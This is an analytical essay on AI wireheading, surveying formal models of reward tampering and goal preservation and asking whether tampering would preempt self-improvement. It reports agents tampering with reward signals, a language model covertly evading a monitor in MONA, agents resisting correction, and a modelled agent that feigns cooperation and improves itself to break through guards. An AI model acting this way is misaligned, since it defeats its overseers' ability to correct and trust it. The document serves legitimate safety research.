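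Ring and Orseau present their results as "statements" backed by "arguments" rather than as theorems with proofs, though they give proofs where they can. The argument about the reinforcement learner is the strongest of the four because it takes only a few lines of algebra, which anyone can check. It is also the one the wireheading argument depends on. The argument about the knowledge-seeker rests partly on the expectation that a learning agent will come to act like a fully informed one.

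### Wireheading on a grid

Aslanides also built a small world in which an agent can wirehead. The agent is a scaled-down AIXI that considers a limited set of possible environments and samples possible futures instead of computing them all. It searches a maze of square tiles for a dispenser, a tile that gives reward. In the thesis's standard ten-by-ten maze, the dispenser gives reward three times in four.

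For this demonstration Aslanides added one more tile. If the agent steps on it, the reward in every later input becomes the largest whole number that the programming language JavaScript handles safely, about 10^16.

The agent plans six steps ahead. At first it explores normally, looking for the dispenser. As soon as the special tile is within six steps, it abandons the search and goes to the tile. Once it reaches the tile, every action brings the same enormous reward, so it has no incentive to do anything useful.

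Aslanides considers wireheading the most rational course for a reward maximizer "almost by definition" and designed the demonstration to show it, so it is more an illustration than a test. The agent headed for the tile before ever stepping on it, so its model must already have included the tile's effect. The agent did not have to discover that it could change its reward, or work out how. It also had no way to make itself a better planner, so it never faced a choice between tampering with its reward and improving itself.

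While the tile was more than six steps away, the agent looked for the dispenser as its designer intended. In this small world, an agent that planned further ahead would presumably have reached the tile and tampered sooner, which fits the sceptics' view that cleverer AIs are more likely to wirehead. The agent also needed some foresight to wirehead at all.

### An agent with nothing to improve

Hutter's first guesses about AIXI went against the wireheading argument on both wireheading and self-improvement. In 2012 he imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, whose reward came partly from its own condition, such as its battery level, and partly from its teachers. He answered "Likely no" to whether the robot would take drugs, in the sense of hacking its reward system, because it would die and lose its long-term reward, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau. He answered "Likely yes"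 to whether it would improve itself, because this would help it get more reward.

Hutter later took a different view on tampering. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) states that reinforcement learners have an incentive to "shortcut the reward sensor", and proposes a different kind of agent for that reason. His 2012 guess relied on the drug being deadly, which the delusion box is not. His guess about self-improvement is harder to assess, because AIXI itself has nothing to improve, though a robot could.

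AIXI has unlimited computing power. It considers every program and every possible future before each action, and this computation takes no cycles and doesn't reduce its reward. Since AIXI already has the highest possible score on the intelligence measure that Hutter developed with Shane Legg, no upgrade could raise its expected reward under its own beliefs. Self-improvement isn't an option for such an agent, so it never has to choose between self-improvement and tampering.

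The agent in the model also gives up nothing by tampering, because one action can both program the box and do something in the inner environment. A reinforcement learner with its reward fixed at 1 could still mop the floor or build a computer in the same cycle, and would be indifferent to whether it did. The formal result thus supports the claim that a reward maximizer would tamper with its reward if it could, but not the claim that it would tamper *instead of* improving itself, which the sceptics also need.

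Ring and Orseau come closest to discussing self-improvement in a footnote about the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the change is worthwhile. They note that this design wouldn't stop an agent from using the delusion box. That makes sense, because requiring proof that a change will bring more reward doesn't protect against the box if the agent's aim is reward. But they don't say whether the machine would use the box before it had rewritten itself many times or only afterwards.

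The second half of the paper lets the environment read and overwrite the agent's code, and therefore considers an agent whose only aim is to survive. Even then, the code runs on an infinitely fast device outside the environment. Changes to the code could damage the agent but could hardly improve its planning, which is already perfect.

AIXI is also not evidence that machines cannot improve much. Hutter writes in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that if AIXI has the maximum possible intelligence, then intelligence has an upper limit, which "at face value" rules out an explosion. He compares this with chess, where a perfect strategy exists in theory but would take more computation than is feasible, and real programs can keep getting closer to it. They might be so far below the limit that their progress would look like an explosion to an observer, and near the limit even a tiny advantage might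 decide which agent gains power. Hutter doubts that humans are close to the limit, though he can't rule it out.

### Newer universal agents

Recent work has fixed several of AIXI's defects, but it has not made the agent give up anything to become more capable. One defect is that AIXI is modeled as separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but knows that nothing in the game can rewrite their mind. A real AI runs on hardware that is part of the world it acts on, so it could alter its own workings or have someone else alter them.

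A related defect is that AIXI cannot consider building its own equal, let alone a more capable successor. AIXI considers only environments that a computer could at least approximate in a certain way, and AIXI itself cannot be approximated that way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI therefore cannot correctly represent a world that contains another AIXI.

Some newer models remove this obstacle. "Reflective" AIXI, for example, extends the set of possible environments so that the agent can reason about others like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it but note one serious limitation. Its computation is still unbounded, "so it is not clear how it treats recursive self-improvement". They call this an interesting research question, though proponents of the wireheading argument claim to have answered it.

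The same paper has a result relevant to whether an agent would find its delusion box. Wyeth and Hutter study a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the world it has to predict. They put it in a simple environment where it sets its own reward, which always equals its last action, 0 or 1. For some sequences of actions, the variant's beliefs never settle on this rule, though a person would spot it at once. A standard mathematical correction to its probabilities fixes the problem in environments without randomness. Wyeth and Hutter chose the sequences that cause the problem to be as difficult as possible, and don't know whether the agent would ever produce one. Still, Ring and Orseau's assumption that the agent has learned about the box may be harder to justify for agents that model themselves.

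*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) replaces AIXI's sum of rewards with almost any utility function on the agent's history of actions and inputs. The function must be continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future make little difference to its value. Without this condition, there may be no best plan. For example, suppose an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t. The agent gets nothing if it never presses the button, but whenever it does press, it would have gotten more by waiting one more step.

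This shows that AIXI's way of learning and planning doesn't depend on seeking reward, which weakens any inference that an ideally intelligent agent would wirehead. But the new agents aren't immune to wireheading, since Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker fits the new definition and uses the box. An agent whose utility function gave no credit for histories in which it had reprogrammed its inputs would also fit, because the history includes the agent's actions, but the designer would first have to know which actions reprogram the inputs.

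The paper also considers how an agent should interpret a program that stops printing. One interpretation is that the agent has died. In an example by Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives a reward of 1 each time, while a risky action gives 2 but has a 50% chance of killing the agent. Each later reward counts half as much as the one before. Always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so of these two plans, the agent does better with the one that gives smaller rewards. An agent might refuse to tamper for the same reason, if tampering could destroy it.

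Genewein and colleagues, who include both Hutter and Orseau, treat AIXI as the far end of a scale that real systems can only approach. They discuss recursive self-improvement separately, as AIs speeding up AI research, and list seven possible bottlenecks on the way to superintelligence, such as running out of data or money. Wireheading is not one of the seven, though they don't claim the list is complete. The closest is the "evaluation problem", in which self-improvement may stall or go wrong because people can't measure superhuman abilities fast enough. This failure of the measurements that guide improvement could happen even if the AI had no interest in its reward.

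Work on approximating AIXI also suggests a more relevant model. Some algorithms come closer to AIXI as they get more computation, although the simplest ones need very rapidly increasing amounts to improve steadily. An agent running such an algorithm would benefit from more computing power but would have to give something up to get it. If it could also reach its reward signal, it would face the choice that the wireheading argument describes, and its decision would depend on what it had to give up for each option.

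## Which agents would choose to change their own reward or goals

AIXI would tamper with its reward because it maximizes only the reward numbers. An agent with a different objective might not, even if it were equally capable and had the same access to its own workings.

Suppose two robots both seek out blue. The first maximizes the number of blue objects in its model of the world, and the second maximizes the number of blue pixels in its camera image. They usually behave alike, and both might paint furniture blue. But if the second robot finds a blue screen, it can reach its maximum by holding the screen in front of its lens, which turns every pixel blue. This wouldn't help the first robot, because its model would still contain the same screen and furniture, and it could no longer see what to paint next.

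An observer watching the robots do their ordinary work could not tell them apart, or tell whether a robot had an objective at all. *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* describes a machine that rolls forward, sweeps its camera around and fires a laser wherever the image is blue enough. Its program only checks the colour of pixels and fires, though anyone watching would conclude that its goal is to destroy blue objects. It doesn't compare possible futures, so it would not seek out or avoid a blue screen.

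Designers usually want something to happen in the world. In Arbital's *Environmental goals*, designers want an agent to put one apricot on a plate, but the agent receives only a video feed and a signal from a person who presses a reward button. Because training has to work through the feed and the button, the agent might come to care about either of them instead of the apricot. The first two premises of the wireheading argument depend on which of the three the agent cares about.

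### Why an agent would keep its goals

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the best-known argument that a capable agent would leave its goals alone. He argues that better algorithms would improve an agent's performance for the rest of its existence, so almost any agent has a strong motive to rewrite itself. But a change to its goals would last just as long. If an arsonist gave a book-loving machine the goal of burning books, the machine would then work against what it cares about now. An agent that can foresee this has reason to protect its goals while it improves the rest of itself.

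Yudkowsky makes the same point by imagining that Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi doesn't want people to die, and he knows the pill would make him more likely to kill, so he refuses it. He decides by the values he has now, so the fact that he might be glad afterwards doesn't count in the pill's favour.

Omohundro applies this reasoning to "counterfeit utility", producing the measure of success without the success. Yampolskiy (2014), in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, gives the human examples of forgers who print money instead of producing anything of value and students who bribe their teachers for grades. He also quotes a passage from Omohundro's 2008 paper about a chess machine whose utility is the number of games it will win. The machine stores a count of its wins in memory and could simply raise it. But when it considers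 becoming a version of itself that does this, its model predicts that this version will spend its time raising the count and win fewer games. The machine therefore leaves the count alone and even guards against changing it.

In his talk, Omohundro also considers a chess machine whose utility function is "make this register as big as possible". That machine has no need to play chess, so he agrees with the sceptics about reward-seeking machines. Goal preservation would make this machine harder to repair, because it would resist attempts to make chess its goal.

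Omohundro allows three exceptions to goal preservation, which all arise because the utility function is physically stored somewhere. A machine with the odd goal of keeping its stored utility function at zero for as long as possible would do best to set it to zero. If storage were scarce, a machine might delete parts of its utility function that it never expected to use. A machine under threat might add to its utility function a desire for revenge even when this would harm it, and show this to its enemies to deter them. Only the first case resembles wireheading, and Omohundro doubts that anyone would want to build such a machine.

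He also argues that safeguards won't stop an intelligent machine from modifying itself. For example, if its designers made it feel revulsion at changing its own code, it might build another machine to do the computing instead. So if advanced agents don't tamper with their rewards, it is more likely because they have nothing to gain than because safeguards prevent them.

### Goals that refer to a learned model

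Omohundro's chess machine will leave its counter alone only if its utility function refers to games of chess as the machine represents them in its model of the world. Such a function is hard to write if the machine has to learn the model, because its designers can't know in advance what the model will look like.

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a solution in which the agent first infers a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then computes its utility from the state of that model. The designers write a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and the agent looks for something in its model that matches it.

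One of his examples amounts to predicting the position of a hidden switch. The switch stays in the same position for four steps, and then its next position is random. The agent sees the switch's position on a display but can overwrite the display, which makes it work like a small delusion box. The agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts the switch's position.

If the agent watches the display, it can predict the switch with certainty on three of every four steps and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it overwrites the display, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it leaves the display alone. An agent that scored 1 for each correct prediction of the *display* would overwrite it and be right every time.

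Hibbard's agent avoids deluding itself because it needs accurate information to score well, but in a fully predictable world it would no longer need to observe the world once it had an accurate model. The designers' description might also match nothing in the model, in which case the agent would fail or keep searching. Hibbard supports his proposal with two examples rather than a proof covering a broad class of agents.

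Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares such an agent to himself when he refuses to become a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would make him stop valuing his health and his wife, both of which he values now. He grants that this protection requires an accurate model, but points out that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer could die trying to dry their hair.

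An agent like this also has a reason to improve itself. Hibbard suggests that model-based utility functions may motivate agents to get better at observing the world, and in the switch example, observing better would raise the agent's score. A robot that has fixed its own reward at the maximum has no reason to improve itself unless it needs to protect that reward.

### Three agents and the offer of "return 1"

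Omohundro's argument assumes that an agent can foresee how a new goal would change its behaviour, and that it judges the result by its current goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes both assumptions and proves what happens when they hold and when they fail.

In this model, each action has two parts. One part acts on the world, and the other selects the agent's utility function for the next step. The agent can leave itself unchanged by selecting its current one. A utility function scores the history so far between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies each score it expects in the future by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, and adds up the results. The highest possible total is therefore 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ).

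Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. It types moves such as "Knight F3" and receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1. Its utility at each step is the latest reward. The agent finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with "return 1", which gives every situation the top score.

Whether the agent uses the command depends on its value function, the formula by which it rates its options. Let u(t) be its utility function at step t, and let h(k) be the history up to step k. The three value functions that the paper compares are

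hedonistic: E_old Σ γ^(k−t) u(k+1)(h(k))

ignorant: E_old Σ γ^(k−t) u(t)(h(k))

realistic: E_new Σ γ^(k−t) u(t)(h(k))

where each sum runs over every step k from t onwards. E_old is the expected value if the agent's current way of choosing actions stays in charge. E_new takes into account how the agent would really choose after modifying itself. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then, while the other two use the one they have now.

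Suppose γ is 0.9, so the highest possible total reward is 10. Careful play earns an average of 0.6 per step, and careless play earns 0.1. An agent that keeps its utility function and plays carefully expects a total of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

The hedonistic agent types the command because "return 1" would give it a score of 1 at every step, for a total of 10. The ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function but assumes that it will keep playing carefully even if it changes itself, so it expects 6 whether or not it types the command. The realistic agent foresees that with "return 1" it would no longer care which moves it made. If its play becomes careless, it expects 0.6 for the current move and 0.1 for each later one, for a total of 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.5. This is less than the 6 it expects from careful play, so it does not type the command.

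| Value function | Keep the utility function | Install "return 1" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Refuses |

The theorem on hedonistic agents holds for any history, because always selecting "return 1" gives the total 1/(1 − γ), and no plan can beat that. The result would be the same if the agent also foresaw how changing its function would affect its later actions, because it would score those actions with the new function too.

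The ignorant agent isn't attracted to "return 1", but might install it by accident, just as it might damage its own circuits. Something similar happened to Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules. Yampolskiy recounts that Eurisko sometimes changed its rules overnight so that making no errors counted as much as making discoveries. It then met its new goal by doing nothing until morning. A realistic agent would have predicted a night without discoveries and kept the old rules.

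Under the theorem on realistic agents, if such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version of it will also choose optimally by the original utility function. In the proof, the agent gives every possible observation at least a small probability. If a new version of itself would respond badly to any of them, switching to that version would lower the agent's expected total utility, so it doesn't switch. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

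Hibbard earlier proved a similar result for agents that modify themselves only when doing so is a strict improvement. Everitt, Filan and colleagues drop this condition, so their result also holds for agents that break ties at random.

They still assume that the agent knows which actions would modify it and what those modifications would do, that nobody else modifies the agent, and that the world responds to the agent's actions but not to its goals. The last assumption rules out Omohundro's revenge case. The theorem also covers only the situations that the agent reaches, so a later version might behave badly in situations that its own choices will never lead to.

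The agent in the theorem, like AIXI, is an ideal planner from the start, so it can't become better at choosing actions. It may still accept faster code that behaves in essentially the same way. The theorem therefore shows that an agent can preserve its goals while accepting harmless changes, but it doesn't show how an imperfect agent would weigh a risky upgrade to its own planning.

The theorem shows only that a realistic agent won't replace its utility function. This limit, given in a footnote, is the most important one for the wireheading argument. The chess agent's utility is the reward it receives, so it might still modify the chess program to send a reward of 1 after every move, which would be worth 10 by the utility function it already has. A realistic agent that seeks reward therefore keeps its goal and also wireheads if it can.

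Goal preservation thus protects against wireheading only if the goal refers to something other than the reward signal. It also has drawbacks. A realistic agent will resist correction if its designers got the utility function wrong, and it may modify itself to stop learning if they want its utility function to change as it learns.

### Scoring plans with the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues apply a similar idea to agents that can rewrite their reward function. The agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores every future state with its current reward function. Let Θ(t) be the settings of the reward function at step t. An ordinary reward maximizer at step k adds up R(S(t); Θ(t)) over the later steps, so it benefits from changing the settings. The modified agent adds up R(S(t); Θ(k)), which uses the settings from step k throughout. A cleaning robot built this way would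 use its present mess counter to evaluate a plan to rewrite that counter, and would find no benefit. Everitt and colleagues credit the idea to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the options with an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its owner wants diamonds in the goal area, but the reward function initially rewards rocks by mistake. If the agent visits the owner's square, the owner corrects the mistake. Two other squares let the agent itself switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds on or off. An ordinary reward maximizer switches both rewards on, then collects both rocks and diamonds.

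An agent that scores plans with its current reward function may still take into account that a new function would change its later actions. In the example, this agent avoids the owner and the two squares so it can keep collecting rocks. A simpler agent plans as though its current reward function will always guide it. It has no reason to avoid the owner or use the squares, and it ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

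The simpler agent is indifferent in much the same way as the ignorant chess player, but here the indifference is useful because it lets the owner correct the agent. However, it also means the agent won't protect its reward function from accidents. These results also require that the reward function score only states of the world and have no direct effect on the world. If other agents could read the reward function, for instance, the agent might change it to persuade them to cooperate.

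An unaltered reward function can still receive false information. In another version of the example, the agent sees only a few squares at a time and can add fake diamonds to its view, as if taping pictures to its camera lens. Scoring plans with the current reward function doesn't prevent this form of the blue-screen trick, because that function counts the fake diamonds too.

Everitt and colleagues borrow Hibbard's idea of having the reward function score the agent's beliefs instead of its camera images. An agent that has taped pictures to its lens can still believe that the goal area is empty. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switched models without adjusting its reward function, it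 would start pursuing the opposite of its previous goal.

An agent that foresees that its reward function won't fit a new predictive model may try to keep its old one. This matters for recursive self-improvement because a better model of the world is an obvious upgrade. The agent could instead adjust its reward function to fit the new model, but only if it can translate between the two models. An AI designed to resist wireheading might therefore be cautious about improving itself, for a reason unrelated to wireheading.

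Everitt and colleagues conclude that, under reasonable assumptions, an agent with both protections would have no incentive to tamper with its reward. They analyze the design's incentives and leave developing and testing practical algorithms to later work.

An agent can also treat rewards as evidence rather than as the goal. In Everitt and Hutter's design, the agent uses its reward signal to learn a utility function. A constraint on its actions, which depends on the agent's beliefs, removes the incentive to wirehead.

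Without such a constraint, an agent that is unsure what its reward stands for may want to tamper in order to find out. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an agent that considers two explanations of its reward. One is that the reward is whatever number someone enters at a certain keyboard, and the other is more benign. The agent could learn which is right by taking over the keyboard. The paper's pessimistic agent would value the takeover no more than it would if the benign explanation were true. In that case the takeover would presumably have little value because the operators would be unhappy, so the agent wouldn't try it.

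### How the sceptics reply

Yampolskiy doubts that agents can predict the effects of changing themselves well enough. Gandhi knows exactly what the pill does, but a real agent would have to work out what each modification would do. Judging 99% of them correctly would not be enough. Yampolskiy says a superintelligent machine makes trillions of decisions a second, so it would go wrong as soon as someone turned it on.

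That conclusion doesn't follow, because few of those decisions would be about self-modification, and the agent could test changes on a copy first. Mistakes could still accumulate. If each modification had an independent 1% chance of being a mistake, an agent would have only about a 37% chance of making a hundred modifications without a mistake. But most mistakes would presumably break something or shift the agent's goal slightly, rather than install "return 1". An agent that did install "return 1" would have no reason to change back, so the number of wireheaded agents might grow over time, but many of them would already have improved themselves repeatedly by then.

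Yampolskiy also suggests that an agent that fully understands its own design may realize that its overall aim is to fulfil goals in general, and so switch to easier ones. This describes the hedonistic agent, but a realistic agent has no such general aim and would not gain one by understanding its design.

Tomasik (2014) suggests that agents may avoid wireheading either because they are too dumb to know how to do it or because they are smart enough to see that it would make them worse at achieving their current goals. He considers this speculative. Neither reason would apply to an agent of intermediate intelligence that could find the command for "return 1" but not foresee what it would do. Such an agent might tamper with its reward by accident even if it cared about the world.

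Sceptics have a stronger argument when they reply that a trained AI need not care about the goal its developers intended. Omohundro's second machine, which maximizes the number in its register, could understand chess as well as the first and still raise that number, so understanding alone doesn't protect an AI from wireheading.

An agent can resist wireheading without having the goal its developers intended. Suppose a chess machine comes to value chess sets arranged in checkmate. It would dismay its developers by turning more and more matter into chess sets. But it would have no reason to raise its reward counter, since that wouldn't produce any more sets, and it would have a reason to improve itself, since greater capability would let it make more.

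This also answers the sceptics' charge of inconsistency. The difficulty is in giving an AI a good goal, but an AI that firmly grasps a bad one would also have no interest in the counter. The sceptics can still ask why training would produce a goal about the world at all, when the counter and the wins agree throughout training, and neither side can answer that from the definition of a goal.

Some sceptics accept that an advanced AI may refuse to do anything it recognizes as wireheading. In their revised version of Bach's theorem, the AI takes the easiest shortcut that it doesn't consider cheating. For example, a paperclip maximizer might conclude that the universe is infinite and already contains infinitely many paperclips, and stop making more.

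If this means that the AI fools itself, it is hard to see how that would work. The AI would have to recognize that an action hacks its reward in order to choose it, while also failing to recognize this. But the paperclip example doesn't require self-deception. If the AI's utility is the total number of paperclips in existence, and it believes that total is infinite whatever it does, no action is better than any other. It would be as indifferent as a robot with its counter at the maximum, even though it had not tampered with anything.

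The reply therefore extends the argument to some AIs that don't seek reward. But it works only if the goal has a loophole that the AI can reach easily and that leaves nothing more to gain. An AI that counted only the paperclips it had made itself would find no such loophole in an infinite universe. Many other loopholes would still give the AI a reason to become more capable. If a bad measure rewards a robot for using bleach, for example, greater capability could help it use more. Designers may never manage to list every loophole in advance, but the sceptics' argument requires every AI that could drive an intelligence explosion to find one that makes further improvement pointless.

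### Whether training produces a reward-seeker

All these agents have an explicit objective, but developers who train an AI with rewards don't write one into it. In his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward in training mainly strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets reward after picking up litter, it becomes more likely to pick up litter in similar situations. It needn't represent the reward or want it. By the time the robot can understand its reward counter, it may already care about other things, and it would then have Gandhi's reason to leave the counter alone.

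If Turner is right, the first premise can be false even for an AI that developers trained only with reward. The AI could even resemble the laser robot, with many useful habits and no single goal behind them. But his argument shows only that training doesn't have to produce a reward-seeker.

More recent critics argue that modern training might still produce a reward-seeking agent. Developers now train a single model on many kinds of tasks, each graded in its own way. Working out what the grader will reward and then doing it helps with all of them, and training strengthens this habit whenever it leads to a high reward. They also point out that some agents learn to predict reward and choose their actions based on those predictions, which makes them more like the reward maximizers in the formal models.

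A model can try to please the grader on its current task without planning to control its reward for as long as possible. Developers also can't easily tell from a model's behaviour whether it seeks reward at all. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports wireheading by language models when the grades they gave themselves determined their reward, but training could make a model grade itself generously without making it want a high reward.

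## Whether tampering is cheaper than becoming more capable

Suppose training does produce an AI that seeks reward, and the AI can in principle change its reward signal. The third premise of the wireheading argument is that tampering takes this AI less effort than becoming more capable, and that it can tamper first. Tampering involves more than changing one number, which by itself looks easier than redesigning a mind. The AI also has to discover that it can change the number, get access to it, and keep its owner from noticing and undoing the change.

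### What tampering costs

Tampering can be much harder to discover than to carry out. Everitt and colleagues describe a bug in some versions of the game *Super Mario* that lets a player run any program from inside the game by making certain moves in a certain order. An agent that knew the moves could probably set its score to the maximum quickly, but it would hardly ever find them through random play.

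Other agents might discover a way to tamper with their reward with very little effort. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The robot needs no access to code and only has to stand still.

How hard the reward function is to access depends mostly on the developer. If it runs on a separate computer, the agent has to break into that computer, and good security makes this slower and riskier.

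The risk of being noticed depends on whether anyone can recognize the behaviour. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to rewrite loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject each one using only the rewritten text. They invented the data so that using nationality raised the reward, and a second model acted as a monitor, penalizing any mention of it. The first model learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor almost never flagged this.

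The model was evading a monitor rather than wireheading, and the penalty may not have caused the evasion. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still kept them out of its summaries and passed the information on covertly. The researchers suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. Still, the model evidently needed very little effort to get past the monitor.

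Becoming more capable also takes effort, and may take more over time. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a self-improving AI has to test each new version of itself, and that testing becomes harder and eventually intractable as the AI grows more complex. Each gain in capability might also make tampering easier. If both trends hold, tampering will become more attractive relative to further improvement after every round of self-improvement, which favours the sceptics.

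### Learning by accident and working it out

An agent that learns purely by trial and error cannot know that tampering increases its reward until it has tampered. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues note that in standard reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a situation only by being in it. For example, a robot that has never entered the shower has no evidence about what the shower does to its sensor.

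They prove that a reward maximizer can end up preferring a false reward of this kind and earning almost none of the reward its designers intended. The proof covers environments in which the agent can get from any situation to any other, so it can safely try everything. They acknowledge that real environments rarely allow this. A real robot might break, or its owner might switch it off, before it found the shower.

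Turner later limited his argument in *Reward is not the optimization target* to training methods that work roughly this way, without using a model to predict the results of untried actions. Such training can't strengthen tampering until the AI has tampered once. After that, training might strengthen it quickly, and the AI wouldn't need to understand why. Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses to get reward without doing the task rather than do the task without getting reward, even if it contains no representation of reward.

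Tampering by habit may already exist. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more likes. If the algorithms are meant to show people useful content, they would be tampering with the source of their reward, presumably without being aware of it.

An agent that plans with a good model of the world can discover tampering by thinking alone, without first doing it by accident. If its model includes the computer that calculates its reward, it can predict what would happen if it changed the program, just as it can predict that a fall would damage it without ever having fallen.

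Farquhar and colleagues tested both kinds of agent in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. The agent is supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. It earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can push both into the hole and score twice. The second point offsets the penalty for 100 steps, and an episode lasts at most 50, so an agent that counts reward over the whole episode gains by blocking the camera if it has time to finish.

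An agent that computed its plan from the full rules of this world blocked the camera if it looked far enough ahead, but not if it considered only the next reward. A neural network that learned by trial and error also learned to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the released data that this network cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. A network trained instead to look only a short way ahead, and given an overseer's approval for steps that would be useful later, never cheated and did the task 99.9% of the time.

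Tampering was easy to discover here because the board has sixteen squares and training lasted about a million steps. An agent in a data centre would have far more actions to try, and most attempts to break into a computer earn nothing until the last step succeeds. The difference between the learner and the planner should therefore matter much more outside toy worlds. Camera Dropbox also gave the agents no way to improve themselves, so it can't show whether they would have preferred that to tampering.

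### A model of the choice

Suppose an agent can choose a plan that takes k steps, during which it gets no reward, and then brings a reward of r at every step forever. If its discount factor is γ, the plan is worth

γ^k × r / (1 − γ)

The fraction r/(1 − γ) is the value of receiving reward r at every step from now on, and each step of delay multiplies that value by γ. The table uses a discount factor γ of 0.99 and an agent that currently receives a reward of 0.5 per step.

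| Plan | Steps without reward | Reward per step afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 0 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Improve | 50 | 0.9 | 54.5 |
| Tamper with an unguarded signal | 5 | 1 | 95.1 |
| Tamper with a guarded signal | 200 | 1 | 13.4 |
| Improve, then tamper with the guarded signal | 55 | 1 | 57.5 |

If nobody protects the reward signal, the sceptics are right that a reward-seeking AI would tamper with it rather than improve itself. Self-improvement would increase its reward, but tampering would increase it far more and leave no higher reward to gain.

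If the developers guard the signal so well that tampering takes 200 steps, trying it straight away is worth much less to the agent than carrying on as before. But if improving for 50 steps would let the agent get past the guard in 5, its best plan is to improve first and tamper afterwards, so making the reward hard to reach gives the agent a reason to become more capable.

The model's numbers are invented. In it, tampering at once and improving first both end with a reward of 1 per step, so the agent prefers whichever reaches that reward sooner. It tampers at once if the guard would delay it by fewer than 55 steps, and improves first if the delay would be longer.

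Improvement might not help the agent much against the guard. In that case, once the agent earns 0.9 per step, it has little left to gain, and tampering is worthwhile only if it takes 10 steps or fewer. If tampering takes longer, the agent improves and then keeps doing its job, which is worth 54.5. If the guard is strong enough, the agent improves itself whether or not improvement helps much against the guard.

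The choice also depends on how patient the agent is. An agent with a discount factor below about 0.87 would not give up five steps of reward to tamper. Between about 0.87 and 0.988, it would tamper with an unguarded signal but would not spend 50 steps improving itself to earn 0.9. The third premise is most secure for agents in this range. If the developers guard the signal for 200 steps, an agent with a discount factor of 0.95 neither tampers nor improves itself, and carries on working.

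The risk of being caught can also reverse the choice, though the threat of repair deters tampering much less than the threat of shutdown. Suppose tampering takes the agent 5 steps, and its owner has a 1% chance of noticing at each later step. If the owner then switches the agent off for good, tampering is worth 47.8, which is less than carrying on as before. If the owner only restores the old reward function and puts the agent back to work at 0.5 per step, tampering is still worth 71.4.

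Among other simplifications, the model assumes that the agent knows all these figures, which a learner would not, and that the agent earns nothing while it improves. If the agent could keep working at the same time, it would give up less reward by improving, and a weaker guard would be enough to make improvement the better first move.

### Improving in order to tamper

How much the agent would improve itself before tampering depends on how well the reward is guarded. Suppose each round of improvement takes 50 steps and halves the time needed to break in, and the agent's only goal is to reach the maximum reward as soon as possible. If breaking in would take 10,000 steps at first, the quickest route is seven rounds of improvement, which take 350 steps, followed by a break-in of about 78 steps. If breaking in would take a million steps at first, the quickest route includes fourteen rounds.

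In this example, the agent still stops improving itself eventually, as the sceptics predict. But it improves more before then if the guard is better, and fourteen halvings would make it about 16,000 times faster at breaking in than when it started. If the developers kept strengthening the guard as the agent improved, tampering might never become the better choice.

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) also describes a reward maximizer that takes over the world before it maximizes its own reward. This extreme case would require abilities far beyond those of current systems, so the AI would have a strong reason to acquire them before it tampered with its reward.

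An agent might also put off tampering until it was less likely to be caught, and appear to be a good worker in the meantime. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* predicts that a selfish AI would cooperate while cooperation served its interests and turn on people "the moment that changes". If becoming more capable would bring that moment closer, the agent has a reason to improve itself while doing what its developers ask.

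### Which ability arrives first

People who see wireheading as a safety valve against self-improvement can reply that an AI will never have to choose between improving itself and a difficult break-in to its reward system, because it will have found an easy trick for getting reward much earlier in training.

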